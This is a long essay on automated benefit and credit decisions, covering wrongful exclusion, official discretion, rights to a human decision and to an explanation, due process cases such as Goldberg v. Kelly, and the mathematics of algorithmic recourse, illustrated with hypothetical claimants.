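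Delegation can still be reasonable. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives the example of medical decisions, where patients trust doctors whose values differ somewhat from their own because the doctors' greater competence outweighs the difference. But it also proves that if the two parties' values differ, delegating universally requires near-perfect alignment, even when both face the same range of problems. This favours selective delegation. An agency might, for instance, let a program approve straightforward claims but not refuse any.

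### Where discretion goes

Officials also must handle cases the rule-makers did not foresee. Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among the responses the law permits, such as a fine or a warning. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called the teachers, police officers and welfare workers who exercise it "street-level bureaucrats", and argued that their choices in individual cases add up to the policy the public actually experiences.

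Computers have moved much of this freedom to the people who design the systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises a 2002 account by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, in which officials who deal with the public have little left to decide once computers issue nearly all decisions about student loans, speeding tickets and tax returns. Responsibility passes to "system-level bureaucrats", the managers and computer experts who turn policy into algorithms and decision trees. For example, a police officer can choose to let a driver off with a warning, but with a speed camera somebody has already ruled that out.

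Suppose the city's letter does reach Ines, the laundry worker in the earlier example, but she spends the next month in hospital with pneumonia and misses the deadline for proving her income. An official who heard this would probably give her two more weeks. The program records only that no proof has arrived, and it ends her claim.

Whether this exclusion is wrongful depends on the city's rules. If they excuse a late reply for good cause, the program has misapplied them, because its designers gave it no way to record a cause. If they set a fixed deadline without exceptions, the program has applied them correctly, and Ines has lost her allowance under a rule that fits her case badly. An official might still have prevented this by phoning the ward before the deadline or by being slow to close the file. New Zealand's automatic stops for late yearly forms are close to this second case.

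A system designer can help Ines too, but only by anticipating her situation. The city could add a box to its form for people who have been in hospital. The next month, a man might miss the deadline because his daughter was in hospital, and later someone else might miss it because their street flooded. The designer can keep adding boxes, or can add one marked "other good reason" and have someone read the answers and use discretion again.

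Discretion can also harm claimants. An official who can extend deadlines can do so only for the claimants he likes, and nobody who applies may ever know. When a computer decides, its designer makes the choice once for everybody, and the agency can publish it. The hospital box also helps patients who are too ill or too timid to argue. Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, two American legal scholars, call the two approaches "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgement, and "codified justice". They predict that AI adjudication, because it is efficient and at least looks impartial, will both encourage and benefit from a shift towards codified justice. If they are right, people will come to regard exceptions like the one Ines needs as irregularities.

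### The case against a right to a human decision

Much depends on having an official to talk to, and European data protection law already contains a qualified right to a human decision. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines the moral basis for such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers decisions by which the state gives people benefits or coerces them, and finds no general justification for the right.

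He first asks what the right would cover. People choose a model's design, training data and goals, so every machine decision already involves human beings. The right must therefore concern when a person is involved, and it would guarantee that someone exercises judgement after the machine has classified the particular individual.

In Huq's view, accuracy does not support such a right. American constitutional law requires procedures that keep errors to an acceptable level overall, but does not guarantee everyone a correct result. He reads the evidence as showing that machines will often make fewer mistakes than people on predictions that both can make. Errors that fall more heavily on one race or sex are a serious problem of equality, but bringing back human officials would not solve it, because they make the same kinds of errors.

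People may have an interest in taking part in decisions about themselves even if it changes nothing, but Huq doubts that this interest is strong enough to justify a right to a human decision. He also doubts that a human decision always respects a person's dignity. An official may assess a claimant in a few minutes, discuss her failings in front of others and take a dislike to her. Welfare claimants in particular face considerable stigma, and some might prefer a program that does not judge them. Huq does not think the hope of mercy can justify a right either, because by definition nobody is entitled to mercy.

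The opportunity to give reasons is the ground that bears most directly on wrongful exclusion. Huq discusses data scientist Cathy O'Neil's account of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. It seems obvious that everyone in Taylor's position should get the same attention.

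Huq thinks the story is misleading because it leaves out what the same right would do in other cases. Reviewers would correct some errors and introduce others. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. People with weak cases would appeal too. Wealth, education and confidence affect who complains, and some undeserving applicants, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors, would persuade reviewers to approve them. In a programme with a fixed budget, they might take money from someone in need. If the law uses a closed list of criteria, even a good reason may be irrelevant because it isn't on the list. He would rather spend scarce resources on auditing the system and improving its data, which would help everyone it misclassifies.

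Huq also rejects the idea that the state must treat people as individuals and never rely on generalisations about groups. Seat-belt laws and bail predictions both rely on such generalisations. But he accepts that statistical evidence is weaker support for blaming someone for a past act. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its absent owner can reasonably guess that the screen is blue, but a friend who walks past and sees it has better grounds, because she would have noticed if it were not. The 25 points that Ines's city gives for a recent change of address resemble the owner's guess, because they would have counted against her whether or not she had a second job. Huq sets this problem aside partly because most of the state's uses of machine learning are predictions. But many benefit exclusions depend on what has already happened, such as whether a family has left the country.

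Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the common standards of its industry. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details to other work. He would keep machines out of some decisions, including those with too little data, those with nothing measurable to predict, and those with an ethical component. The last exception could cover many decisions. Whether a month in hospital excuses a missed deadline is partly an ethical question, so by Huq's own criteria the program may be the wrong choice to decide Ines's case.

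### Judges who could stand in the dock

Huq's critics can object to machine decisions even if machines decide better than people. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) expect arguments from human accuracy to weaken as machines improve, so they base their own argument on democratic equality. They argue that in a democracy, those who make decisions should themselves be liable to face decisions of the same kind. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror can think that she might have been in the defendant's place, which makes the verdict something that citizens impose on one another. A machine could not have been in that place, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

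This gives Weizenbaum's second claim the support it lacked, by explaining how a decision can be correct and still come from the wrong source. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reaches a similar view by considering the nature of moral understanding. It argues that a computer without consciousness or feeling cannot grasp the full weight of moral reasons, and that this matters even if its decisions are no worse than ours. The philosopher John Tasioulas has argued that debates about AI judges focus too much on whether the output is right, and neglect whether anyone can explain the decision, answer for it and stand in a reciprocal relation to the person judged. He is more cautious, however, and does not conclude that a machine could never properly replace a judge.

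Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that democratic government needs role-reversal while judges are human, but argues that role-reversal serves substantive goals that AI judges might achieve in other ways. One plausible goal is to stop judges from being careless with people whose troubles they will never share. A machine has no privileges to protect, so it may not need the same restraint.

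The argument is also somewhat weaker outside the courtroom. An official who handles child benefit may well be a parent who receives it, but an official with a secure salary is unlikely ever to need a housing allowance. The theory requires only that the roles could be reversed, which is possible in principle. An official who has never worried about rent and who confirms whatever is on the screen would therefore meet the requirement, but would not help Ines.

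In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect role-reversal with mercy. They argue that a humane legal system depends on mercy and that nobody can automate it, even in principle. Huq is right that nobody has a right to mercy, but a person might still have a right to ask someone who can grant it. Prisoners petition for pardons on this basis. Ines would need mercy only if the city's deadline had no exceptions. If the flag on her claim is mistaken, the rules entitle her to the allowance, and she needs someone to correct a fact.

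The British case gives a good deal of support to Huq's preference for repairing the system when the mistakes are factual. The restored payroll check helped thousands of people, presumably including some who would never have managed to complain. But it could not clear most of the families that HMRC has accepted as eligible, and many of them will have had to tell HMRC something it did not know. Huq's point about closed lists of criteria does not apply to these families, because they were disputing whether they had left the country, which HMRC was already asking, rather than offering new reasons.

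Better calibration would not have spared all of them either. A flag is well calibrated if 27% of the people it gives a 27% chance of being ineligible are in fact ineligible. The other 73% are eligible, and an agency that stops every flagged payment excludes them all. Any threshold short of certainty will exclude some eligible people, even if, as Huq could object, no sensible agency would act on a 27% chance. If the system is sound, a right to a sound system gives those people no grounds for a challenge. Huq compares them to innocent people convicted under the reasonable doubt standard, which also tolerates some mistakes, but people convicted in criminal courts can appeal.

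There may also be no single correct profile of a person. Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, argues that a machine can compute a person's behaviour in many ways, each producing a different potential identity. A system could use the same records to profile Ines as a tenant hiding a second wage or as one who moved to be nearer a new job. Hildebrandt wants the people these systems affect to help design them and to have effective rights to contest the results.

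These replies do not show that a person must decide every case. Most claimants whom a program approves would gain nothing from waiting for an official. A narrower right would let anyone who loses a service have a person reconsider the decision when she disputes a fact or asks for an exception. Huq's objections are much weaker against this right. Some undeserving claimants would use it, and reviewers would make some new mistakes. A city could reduce both problems by having the reviewer check the disputed fact directly, which in Ines's case would take one call to her former employer.

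## Recourse and the argument that automation removes it

Recourse is a usable way for an excluded person to have the decision reconsidered by someone able to change it. A formal right to reconsideration helps only the people who can use it. Ines could have had that right and still lost her flat, because the city sent the letter about her housing allowance to her old address.

To have recourse, Ines needs a reason specific enough to answer. She can't respond to "Your claim is under review", but if she is told "payroll records show two employers in March", she knows to ring the old laundry. She also needs a chance to be heard, in a form she can manage, by someone with the authority to release the money. And she needs the answer before the exclusion does serious harm, which for her means before she falls badly behind with the rent.

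Complaints, explanations and compensation can all be useful without being recourse. An agency can apologise for a rude letter and leave the refusal standing, or explain the refusal perfectly and decline to discuss it. Compensation comes after the harm, and the claimant usually has to prove the harm to get it, as HMRC required of the families whose child benefit it had wrongly stopped. (Computer scientists also speak of "algorithmic recourse", a change that a person makes to her own circumstances so that the model approves her. It leaves the original decision alone.)

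### The argument in four steps

Critics of automated welfare often rely on an argument of this kind:

1. People shut out of something they need are owed recourse.
2. Recourse requires a specific reason, a chance to be heard, a decider with authority and an answer before serious harm.
3. Automation removes or weakens these things.
4. So an agency that automates such exclusions without replacing what it has removed wrongs people, even when most of its decisions are correct.

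*The Algorithm Said No*, a 2026 essay in The Contrarian by the entrepreneur Reuben Steiger, argues that automated systems take away the reason for a decision, the hearing and the human decision-maker all at once. His main example is Robert Austin, who was living in a car in El Paso with his young daughter in December 2022. They qualified for food stamps, emergency cash and health cover for the girl, but Texas refused them. Whenever Austin rang to ask why, he couldn't reach anyone who could explain. Legal-aid lawyers later traced the refusals to the state's automated eligibility system, which had wrongly turned away thousands of people.

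Austin had no recourse, but one bad system is not enough evidence that automation generally removes recourse, or that he would have fared better if clerks had handled his case.

### What New York owed people before it stopped their money

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) is a famous defence of the claim that people are owed recourse. Welfare recipients in New York City sued because officials had stopped their payments, or were about to, without hearing them first. *The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits*, a 1969 comment in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes a mother of four who lost her benefits after her landlady wrongly reported that the woman's husband visited every night. She asked for a hearing and waited four months. Meanwhile, the family lost their apartment because she couldn't pay the rent, and they moved in with her sister, who had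 nine children and was also on welfare. The woman's own children lost weight and became ill.

After the recipients sued, the city introduced a fairly careful procedure. A caseworker discussed any doubts about eligibility with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed that she was ineligible, the city wrote to her with its reasons and gave her seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. She could send that official a written statement but could not meet him. If he confirmed the decision, the payments stopped. She could then ask for a full hearing before an independent state officer, and would receive the missed payments if she won. State rules required the hearing within ten working days and a decision within twelve more. Officials admitted in court that they did not meet those limits.

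The Court ruled that the city had to hold a hearing before it stopped the money. Otherwise, an eligible person could lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", and would find it hard to fight a bureaucracy while spending the day looking for food. The city had to give the recipient detailed reasons and let her speak directly to the decision-maker and question hostile witnesses. She could bring a lawyer, though the city did not have to provide one. The decision-maker had to be impartial, could not have helped to make the decision under review, and had to state his reasons and the evidence for them. The Court did not require a trial, and it accepted that a single full hearing was enough if the state kept paying until it took place.

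Justice Hugo Black dissented. He objected that the government would have to keep paying people money it had never owed them, and that the majority had turned its own sense of fairness into constitutional law. He also predicted that agencies would respond by investigating new applicants exhaustively before paying them anything.

That prediction points to a gap in *Goldberg*, which protected people already receiving a benefit but not applicants, though an eligible applicant with no money is just as desperate. No government can pay everyone who applies while their cases are pending, so for applicants timely recourse has to mean something else, perhaps a fast decision or a small advance.

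The Court soon limited the ruling. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) it allowed the government to stop disability insurance payments before a full hearing, partly because people did not have to be poor to receive them. It weighed what the person stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to go wrong and how much another safeguard would help, and the cost to the government. So the words "something they need" matter a good deal in the argument, because someone refused money for food cannot wait a month for an answer the way someone refused a store card can.

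These cases settle only what American law requires. The moral argument is simpler. If the rules entitle Ines to an allowance, the city owes it to her. If she disputes the facts and the city refuses to hear her, it decides for itself whether it owes her anything, and it may do so without knowing the decisive fact.

English judges have reached a similar view about timing. In 2025 the High Court considered how DWP diverted part of a tenant's Universal Credit to his housing association to cover rent and arrears. According to Inside Housing's *DWP’s direct payments to landlords from Universal Credit ‘unlawful’, High Court rules*, departmental guidance allowed social landlords' requests for these payments to be granted "without further investigation". The tenant said he genuinely disputed the rent, but he could ask for a review only after DWP had decided on the deductions, and a review could take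 50 days or more. The court found the process unfair because DWP had not heard from him before deciding. DWP already gave some private tenants seven days to object, so it had a way to do this. In *Shakoor v The Secretary of State for Work & Pensions*, a 2026 High Court case about a similar deduction, the judge noted that revised guidance appeared to have dealt with the criticisms.

### Whether recourse needs all four parts

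Someone could accept that people are owed recourse and still think the list is too demanding. The hearing is the requirement most open to doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court insisted that recipients be able to speak because most of them lacked the education to write effectively, and because speaking lets a person respond to whatever the decider seems to think important. But these reasons don't apply to everyone. A deaf claimant may much prefer to write, and plenty of people would rather upload a payslip than take a morning off work.

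But the Court's underlying principle was that the opportunity to be heard has to suit the people who will use it. An online form can meet that standard for somebody with a phone and a data allowance. It fails when it is the only route, as a written statement did in 1970, because it doesn't suit everyone who has to use it.

The other parts are harder to give up. A claimant who is given no reason for a decision has to guess which papers to send. Reaching a sympathetic person in a call centre does not help if that person cannot change the decision. A correction can also come too late. The Contrarian describes the case of Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana. In 2009 the state's automated system cut her off because she had missed an appointment to renew her eligibility while she was in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died.

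### How a program can take recourse away

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, described in *Technological Due Process* (2008) how recourse can weaken without anybody deciding to abolish it. An American agency normally publishes a draft rule for comment before adopting it, and it gives people notice and a hearing when it decides their cases. A computer system can bypass both safeguards. The programmer who translates a benefits rule into code may change its meaning, and the public never gets to comment on the code. The code is then used to decide individual cases, often with a notice that gives no usable reason.

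In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. A claimant refused under one of those rules would not find the mistake in her own papers, because it was in the system. Citron also found that many systems kept no record of how they reached a decision. Officials hearing appeals in those cases could not reconstruct what had happened, and they tended to trust the computer.

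She thought agencies could prevent much of this by making their systems log the facts and rules behind each decision, and by requiring hearing officers to explain in detail why they had relied on the computer's output. Her account therefore supports a weaker claim than Steiger's, namely that automation removes recourse when agencies introduce it carelessly, as they often have.

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant is an example of this, with millions of applicants. The government launched the grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It is worth R370 (about US$23) a month, far too little to buy enough food. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains that under new regulations in April 2022, people could apply only online, and in many cases the computer's decision was treated as final. The system checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases for signs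 of income.

One test treated any bank deposit as income, even if the money was a loan or belonged to someone else. The databases were out of date and full of mistakes, so they were likely to show people in jobs they did not have. An applicant whose cousin had lent her money needed to tell somebody that it was a loan, but the only way to appeal was online.

Gaffley reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million people. Neither the fall in recipients nor the shortfall against the estimate measures wrongful exclusions, because some people will have found work, others never applied, and the estimate may have been too high. Still, a government that pays fewer than a third of the people it expected to qualify has good reason to make it easy to object.

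In July 2023 the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants began a court case. In January 2025 the High Court declared some of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. The government appealed, and by August 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet heard the appeal. Applicants had eventually found a decision-maker with the authority to change the rules, but more than three years after the case began they still had no final answer.

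How much automation was to blame for this is debatable. Ministers wrote the regulations, and clerks working on paper could also have counted every deposit as income. But checking millions of bank accounts by hand would have required a great many clerks, some of whom would have asked applicants where the money came from. Automation let the government check the accounts without employing anyone who could ask. Gaffley does not regard such systems as inherently unlawful, and thinks governments should monitor whether they meet constitutional requirements.

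Other agencies have taken away less recourse. HMRC at least sent families a child benefit questionnaire that explained what HMRC suspected and how to reply, though it had already stopped their payments.

### Human offices that refuse to listen

Officials can make wrongful decisions without computers, as New York's welfare department did when it believed a landlady. Defenders of automation can fairly say that critics compare real software with an imaginary office where a patient official reads every letter.

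British benefits cases supply plenty of evidence for this objection. Before appealing to a tribunal, a claimant must usually ask DWP to look at its decision again, a step called mandatory reconsideration, and get a notice of the result. In April 2024 DWP changed a man's Universal Credit award, and he disputed how it had treated his housing costs. DWP replied that it could not revise the decision because of a "policy issue", and never issued the notice. A tribunal then threw out his appeal, saying it had no power to hear it without a notice. Judge Wikeley reversed that ruling in the Upper Tribunal case *AP v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2025). He held that DWP's conduct could only mean that it had considered whether to revise the award, so the appeal could go ahead.

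The man had asked for his reconsideration on 2 May 2024. Seventeen months later, the Upper Tribunal sent his case to a new panel that would hear the argument about his housing costs for the first time. Whatever software had calculated his award, the obstacle was that officials had declined to send a letter. The reconsideration step has also caused trouble in tax credits, where the Court of Appeal held that it was unlawful to make people go through it before they could appeal, as Willis explains in *Tax credits and mandatory reconsideration*.

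Independent tribunals also fail at this. In *MN v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (II)* (2026), the Upper Tribunal found that a lower tribunal had wrongly refused a man more time to obtain its written reasons. The lower tribunal had held it against him that he gave no details of an earlier request, although nobody had asked him for any. *TM v SSWP (PIP)* (2026), another Upper Tribunal case, concerned a woman who had scored no points for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit. A tribunal had confirmed that decision without a hearing. Its written reasons were inadequate and made inappropriate use of "cut and paste", according to the Child Poverty Action Group's *Caselaw summaries* for advisers.

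Time limits can also stop people from challenging decisions. Two claimants, TR and GD, lost their appeals against decisions several years old because tribunals considered the appeals too late and saw no "official error". Garden Court North Chambers' *Social security appeal rights strengthened by major appeal court decision* reports that three Upper Tribunal judges rejected this approach in 2025, holding that a person can ask DWP to correct an official error at any time.

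Hearings change many decisions. According to Toth, in *Woman wrongly denied Pip for using noise-cancelling headphones and Alexa, court rules* (2026), 74% of PIP appeals that reach a tribunal succeed. This does not mean that three-quarters of all refusals are wrong, because people with good cases are more likely to persist. But benefit appeals now take nine months on average and 129,000 cases are waiting, so bringing back human officials would do little for people at the end of that queue.

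The objection defeats any version of the argument that assumes that having officials is itself a form of recourse. The conclusion still holds, because an agency that gives people no usable answer wrongs them whether it uses clerks or software. But the agency should compare automation with the recourse the old office actually provided. If that office never listened to anyone, automating it takes away little, and the agency still owes people what the office failed to give them.

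One difference favours the critics. Officials vary, so a claimant whom one clerk dismisses may do better with another, but a program with a wrong rule will reject her claim again.

### Software that keeps better records than a clerk

Computers can also record and explain decisions better than officials do. A clerk who refused a claim may remember nothing about it, and may have written only "income too high" on the file. A program can record every fact it used, the source and date of each, and the rule it applied. Ines's city could print on her letter that a payroll file of a certain date showed €1,500 from each of two laundries. Few officials would write a letter this exact, but a program could produce one for every flagged tenant at almost no extra cost.

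For systems that apply fixed rules or match records, this seems right, and it is the best reason to doubt that automation must weaken recourse. But an agency still has to send the information to the claimant, and many agencies withhold it, sometimes because they fear fraudsters would learn from it.

A machine-learning model is more difficult because its log may hold hundreds of inputs and a score of 0.83, which Ines cannot dispute in any useful way. American credit law deals with a simpler form of this problem. Under the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific principal reasons, and may not say merely that she failed to reach the qualifying score. A typical reason, which she can check, is that her card balances are too high for her credit limits. Privacy International adds that the organisations using profiles need insight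 into them too. An agency that doesn't understand its own model can hardly tell a claimant what to answer.

Even an excellent record supplies only the reason. Somebody must still read Ines's reply and be able to act on it.

### When most of the decisions are correct

An agency might accept all this and say that it cannot afford to hear people first. In *Goldberg* the majority admitted that the state would pay some ineligible people while they waited for a hearing, and would probably never recover the money. It answered that the state could limit the cost by holding hearings promptly and using its staff well.

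Speed matters because the sums involved grow with the wait. As a rough illustration, suppose the 1,800 ineligible and 4,900 eligible claimants flagged by the test above each receive €400 a month, and the agency takes a month to check every flag. If it keeps paying during the checks, €720,000 goes to ineligible people. If it stops the payments first, it withholds €1.96 million from people who are entitled to it. With a nine-month wait like the one at British tribunals, the payments to ineligible people grow to nearly €6.5 million, and paying throughout becomes hard to defend to taxpayers.

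The agency controls much of that delay. It has a reason to hurry if it keeps paying during the review, because a slow review then costs it money, but if it stops payments first, the delay costs the claimants instead. This is a practical argument for hearing people before stopping their payments, and it does not depend on any view about dignity.

The argument would still apply if the test were much better and 98% of the exclusions were correct, because it is about refusing to hear the person who points out a mistake. The agency could reply that no procedure gets everything right and that an occasional honest mistake does not wrong the remaining 2%, but that would answer only a complaint about the mistakes themselves. Ines could accept that the city will sometimes misread a payroll file and still object that it gave her no way to say so.

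It is less clear that the agency wrongs the other 98%, who would have lost anyway. Some philosophers would say it does, because it treats them as people it need not answer. A more cautious view is that the agency only puts them at risk, since nobody can know beforehand which refusals are mistaken. The argument's conclusion follows even on the cautious view. Better accuracy weakens the case for expensive hearings, as the Court recognised in *Mathews*, but it does not remove the need for some way to object. Where the loss is small and the system makes very few mistakes, a phone line staffed by a competent person may be enough.

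American law has applied this idea to data matching since 1988. The Contrarian notes that the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act bars agencies from cutting someone off because of a computer match until they have verified the match and let the person respond. Steiger complains that such rules have force only when somebody sues, and that the people who most need them are the least able to sue.

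### Rights to an explanation

European law has concentrated on giving people the reason for a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and separately to human intervention and a chance to contest the result. Lawyers have argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation of the particular decision made about them. The preamble mentions such a right but is not binding.

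The EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a formula nor a description of every computational step would be enough. The agency might, for example, tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

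The court also dealt with trade secrets, which SCHUFA had relied on in the earlier case. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's.

The judges tied the explanation to recourse, reasoning that a person cannot effectively contest a decision she does not understand. But she normally has to ask for the information, and the organisation has a month to answer and can take two more months in complicated cases. That may be quick enough for a phone contract, but a tenant who has missed out on a housing payment needs the letter telling her so to include the reason.

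Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation bases on the output of most kinds of "high-risk" AI system. High-risk systems include those that judge eligibility for essential public benefits and those that score people's credit. A person who believes such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's provisions on automated decisions, the article also applies when an official genuinely makes the decision with a computer's help. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

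Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and govern high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those used in benefits and credit. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, but the right it grants covers only high-risk systems and may be hard to enforce before the rules defining them take effect.

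Article 86 will also not cover many of the exclusions that simple programs cause, because the Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people have written. A European agency that automatically stopped payments when a yearly form was late, as New Zealand does, would probably not have to explain this to anyone under the article.

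## Changing oneself to satisfy the system, or contesting its decision

When a lender tells an applicant that her income is too low, she can try to earn more, or she can show that the lender has her income wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that computer scientists have put far more work into helping people change than into helping them object. The two responses require different information, and advice on how to change can distract a person from a mistake in her file.

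### The cheapest change that would work

Algorithmic recourse got its mathematical form from Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. They describe an applicant by a list of features, x, such as her income and her number of credit cards. A model, f, turns the list into +1 (accept) or −1 (refuse). For someone the model refuses, they look for an action, a, which is a list of changes to her features, by solving this problem:

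minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

In words, they want the cheapest change that the person can actually make and that would get her accepted by the same model.

A(x) is the set of feasible actions for someone with features x. It excludes changes to fixed features, such as age. Some features can change in only one direction, such as having a doctorate, which a person can gain but not lose. Others, such as the number of credit cards a person has, must be whole numbers, so A(x) excludes changes that would result in a fraction.

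Ustun and colleagues measure the difficulty of an action, which they call its cost, by how far a person would have to move relative to everyone else. Going from the 50th to the 75th percentile of income is a shift of 0.25. One of their cost functions uses the largest shift that an action involves. Another treats a rise from the 90th to the 95th percentile as harder than one from the 50th to the 55th. Unless an expert adjusts the figures, both make the big assumption that a given shift is equally hard on every feature.

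Suppose a lender accepts scores of 6 or more and calculates them like this:

score = 2 × income in £10,000s + years at address − 3 × missed payments

Joan earns £30,000, has lived at her address for a year and has one missed payment on her record. She scores 6 + 1 − 3 = 4, and the lender refuses her. She would be accepted with two more years at the address, another £10,000 of income, or one more year and another £5,000. Ustun and colleagues call a list of such options a "flipset" and suggest that lenders send one with each refusal.

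### People whom no change would help

Joan can always succeed by waiting, because her years at the address can keep rising. But suppose the lender counts at most five years. A pensioner with a fixed income of £15,000 and one missed payment can then never score more than 3 + 5 − 3 = 5. He can't raise his pension or undo the missed payment, so the problem has no solution. The method can prove this, whereas a cruder search might only fail to find a solution.

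Small design choices can exclude people in this way. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers and found that some of the models left people with no feasible change that would alter the decision. The cause was a feature recording whether a customer had ever defaulted. They suggested replacing it with one for recent defaults, so that an old default would eventually stop counting against a customer.

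*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) compared types of model on another credit dataset. Two were about equally accurate, but one left 22.3% of the people it refused with no feasible change that would get them approved, and the other 31.3%. The lender could therefore have shut out fewer people with little or no loss of accuracy. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers ruled out only changes that are impossible for everybody, and a particular applicant may face further obstacles. The researchers also found that a popular method for generating advice recommended impossible changes to 42.1% of the people one model refused.

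Such exclusions can also keep errors from being found. A lender sees repayments only from people it has lent to, so someone who can never get a loan can never show, by repaying one, that the model misjudged him.

More recent work checks whole groups at once. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) examined a tool that Pennsylvania developed to assess offenders' risk at sentencing. They found two groups, defined only by age and sex, that the tool could never rate as low-risk, whatever their criminal history. They did this without offenders' records, because the scoring rules are public. In other models, the groups depended on combinations of fixed features, which an auditor looking at one trait at a time could easily miss.

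Designers sometimes want a result that people can't change by changing something about themselves. An agency that screens for fraud, for example, doesn't want a fraudster to clear a flag by altering a trivial detail. But an honest person with the same flag can't clear it that way either, so they need a way to contest it.

### When the record is wrong

Suppose that Joan never missed a payment, and that a clerk entered somebody else's missed payment on her record. Correcting the entry raises her score to 7, so the lender's rule accepts her at once. If the pensioner's missed payment is also an error, correcting it gives him a score of 8, with his five years at his address. He has no algorithmic recourse, but he could contest the refusal and win.

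The formula would not have helped either of them find the mistake. A missed payment is in the past, so the method treats it as fixed and uses only income and years at the address. "Earn £10,000 more" is correct advice about the model, but following it would take Joan a great deal of unnecessary effort.

Algorithmic recourse assumes that the decision was right. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe recourse as cooperative and aimed at a future decision, whereas contesting is adversarial and aimed at a past one. They add that the features most useful for contesting, such as race or age, are usually ones people cannot change, so a single explanation will rarely serve both purposes. A lender could exploit this by choosing, from several true explanations, the one least likely to cause it trouble, a practice for which Huang and Grote borrow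 the term "explanation hacking".

An American lender must give its principal reasons for a refusal, which makes it harder to leave out the missed payment. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), so Joan might not realise that she lost three points because of the entry. Freiesleben and colleagues propose showing people the data used about them and letting them try a limited number of other values in the model. If Joan proves that her true record would have passed, the lender can defend its refusal only by doubting its own model.

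A correction doesn't always change the result. If Joan earned £20,000, she would score 2 with the false entry and 5 without it. The lender would refuse her either way, so the exclusion would not be wrongful, but the correction would reduce the further time she needs at her address from four years to one.

Algorithmic recourse fits benefits less well than loans. Ines, the laundry worker whose city flagged her housing allowance, could clear the flag by declaring the €3,000 in the payroll file, so that her declared and recorded incomes matched. But the declaration would be false, and it would put her over the €2,000 limit. An eligible claimant already qualifies for the benefit, so advice to change her circumstances is usually useless and may be harmful.

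### Facts, rules and authority

A person can contest the facts behind a decision, the rule that made those facts grounds for refusal, or the authority of whoever applied the rule.

Joan contests a fact when she says that she paid on time. Or she might offer a fact that the score leaves out, such as that her payment was late because her bank's systems had failed. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a student accused of cheating who produces her drafts. Unlike a professor, a model with a fixed list of inputs cannot take the drafts into account.

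How much proof Joan needs depends on what she is asking for. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence enough to overturn the decision. A bank statement showing that the money left Joan's account should trigger a review. The lender can then ask the creditor whether the money arrived, which is much easier for a lender to do than for Joan.

Joan contests the rule if she accepts that every entry is correct but objects to giving points for years at an address, because this counts against people who move for work. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests used to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The objection was that the results were irrelevant to the work and shut out people with certain mental health conditions, so he did not need to show that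 anyone had marked his test wrongly.

Detecting discrimination can take a lot of work, even with access to the model. A rejected applicant might still be rejected if she were white, or if she were a man, but accepted if she were a white man. With ten yes-or-no traits, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test.

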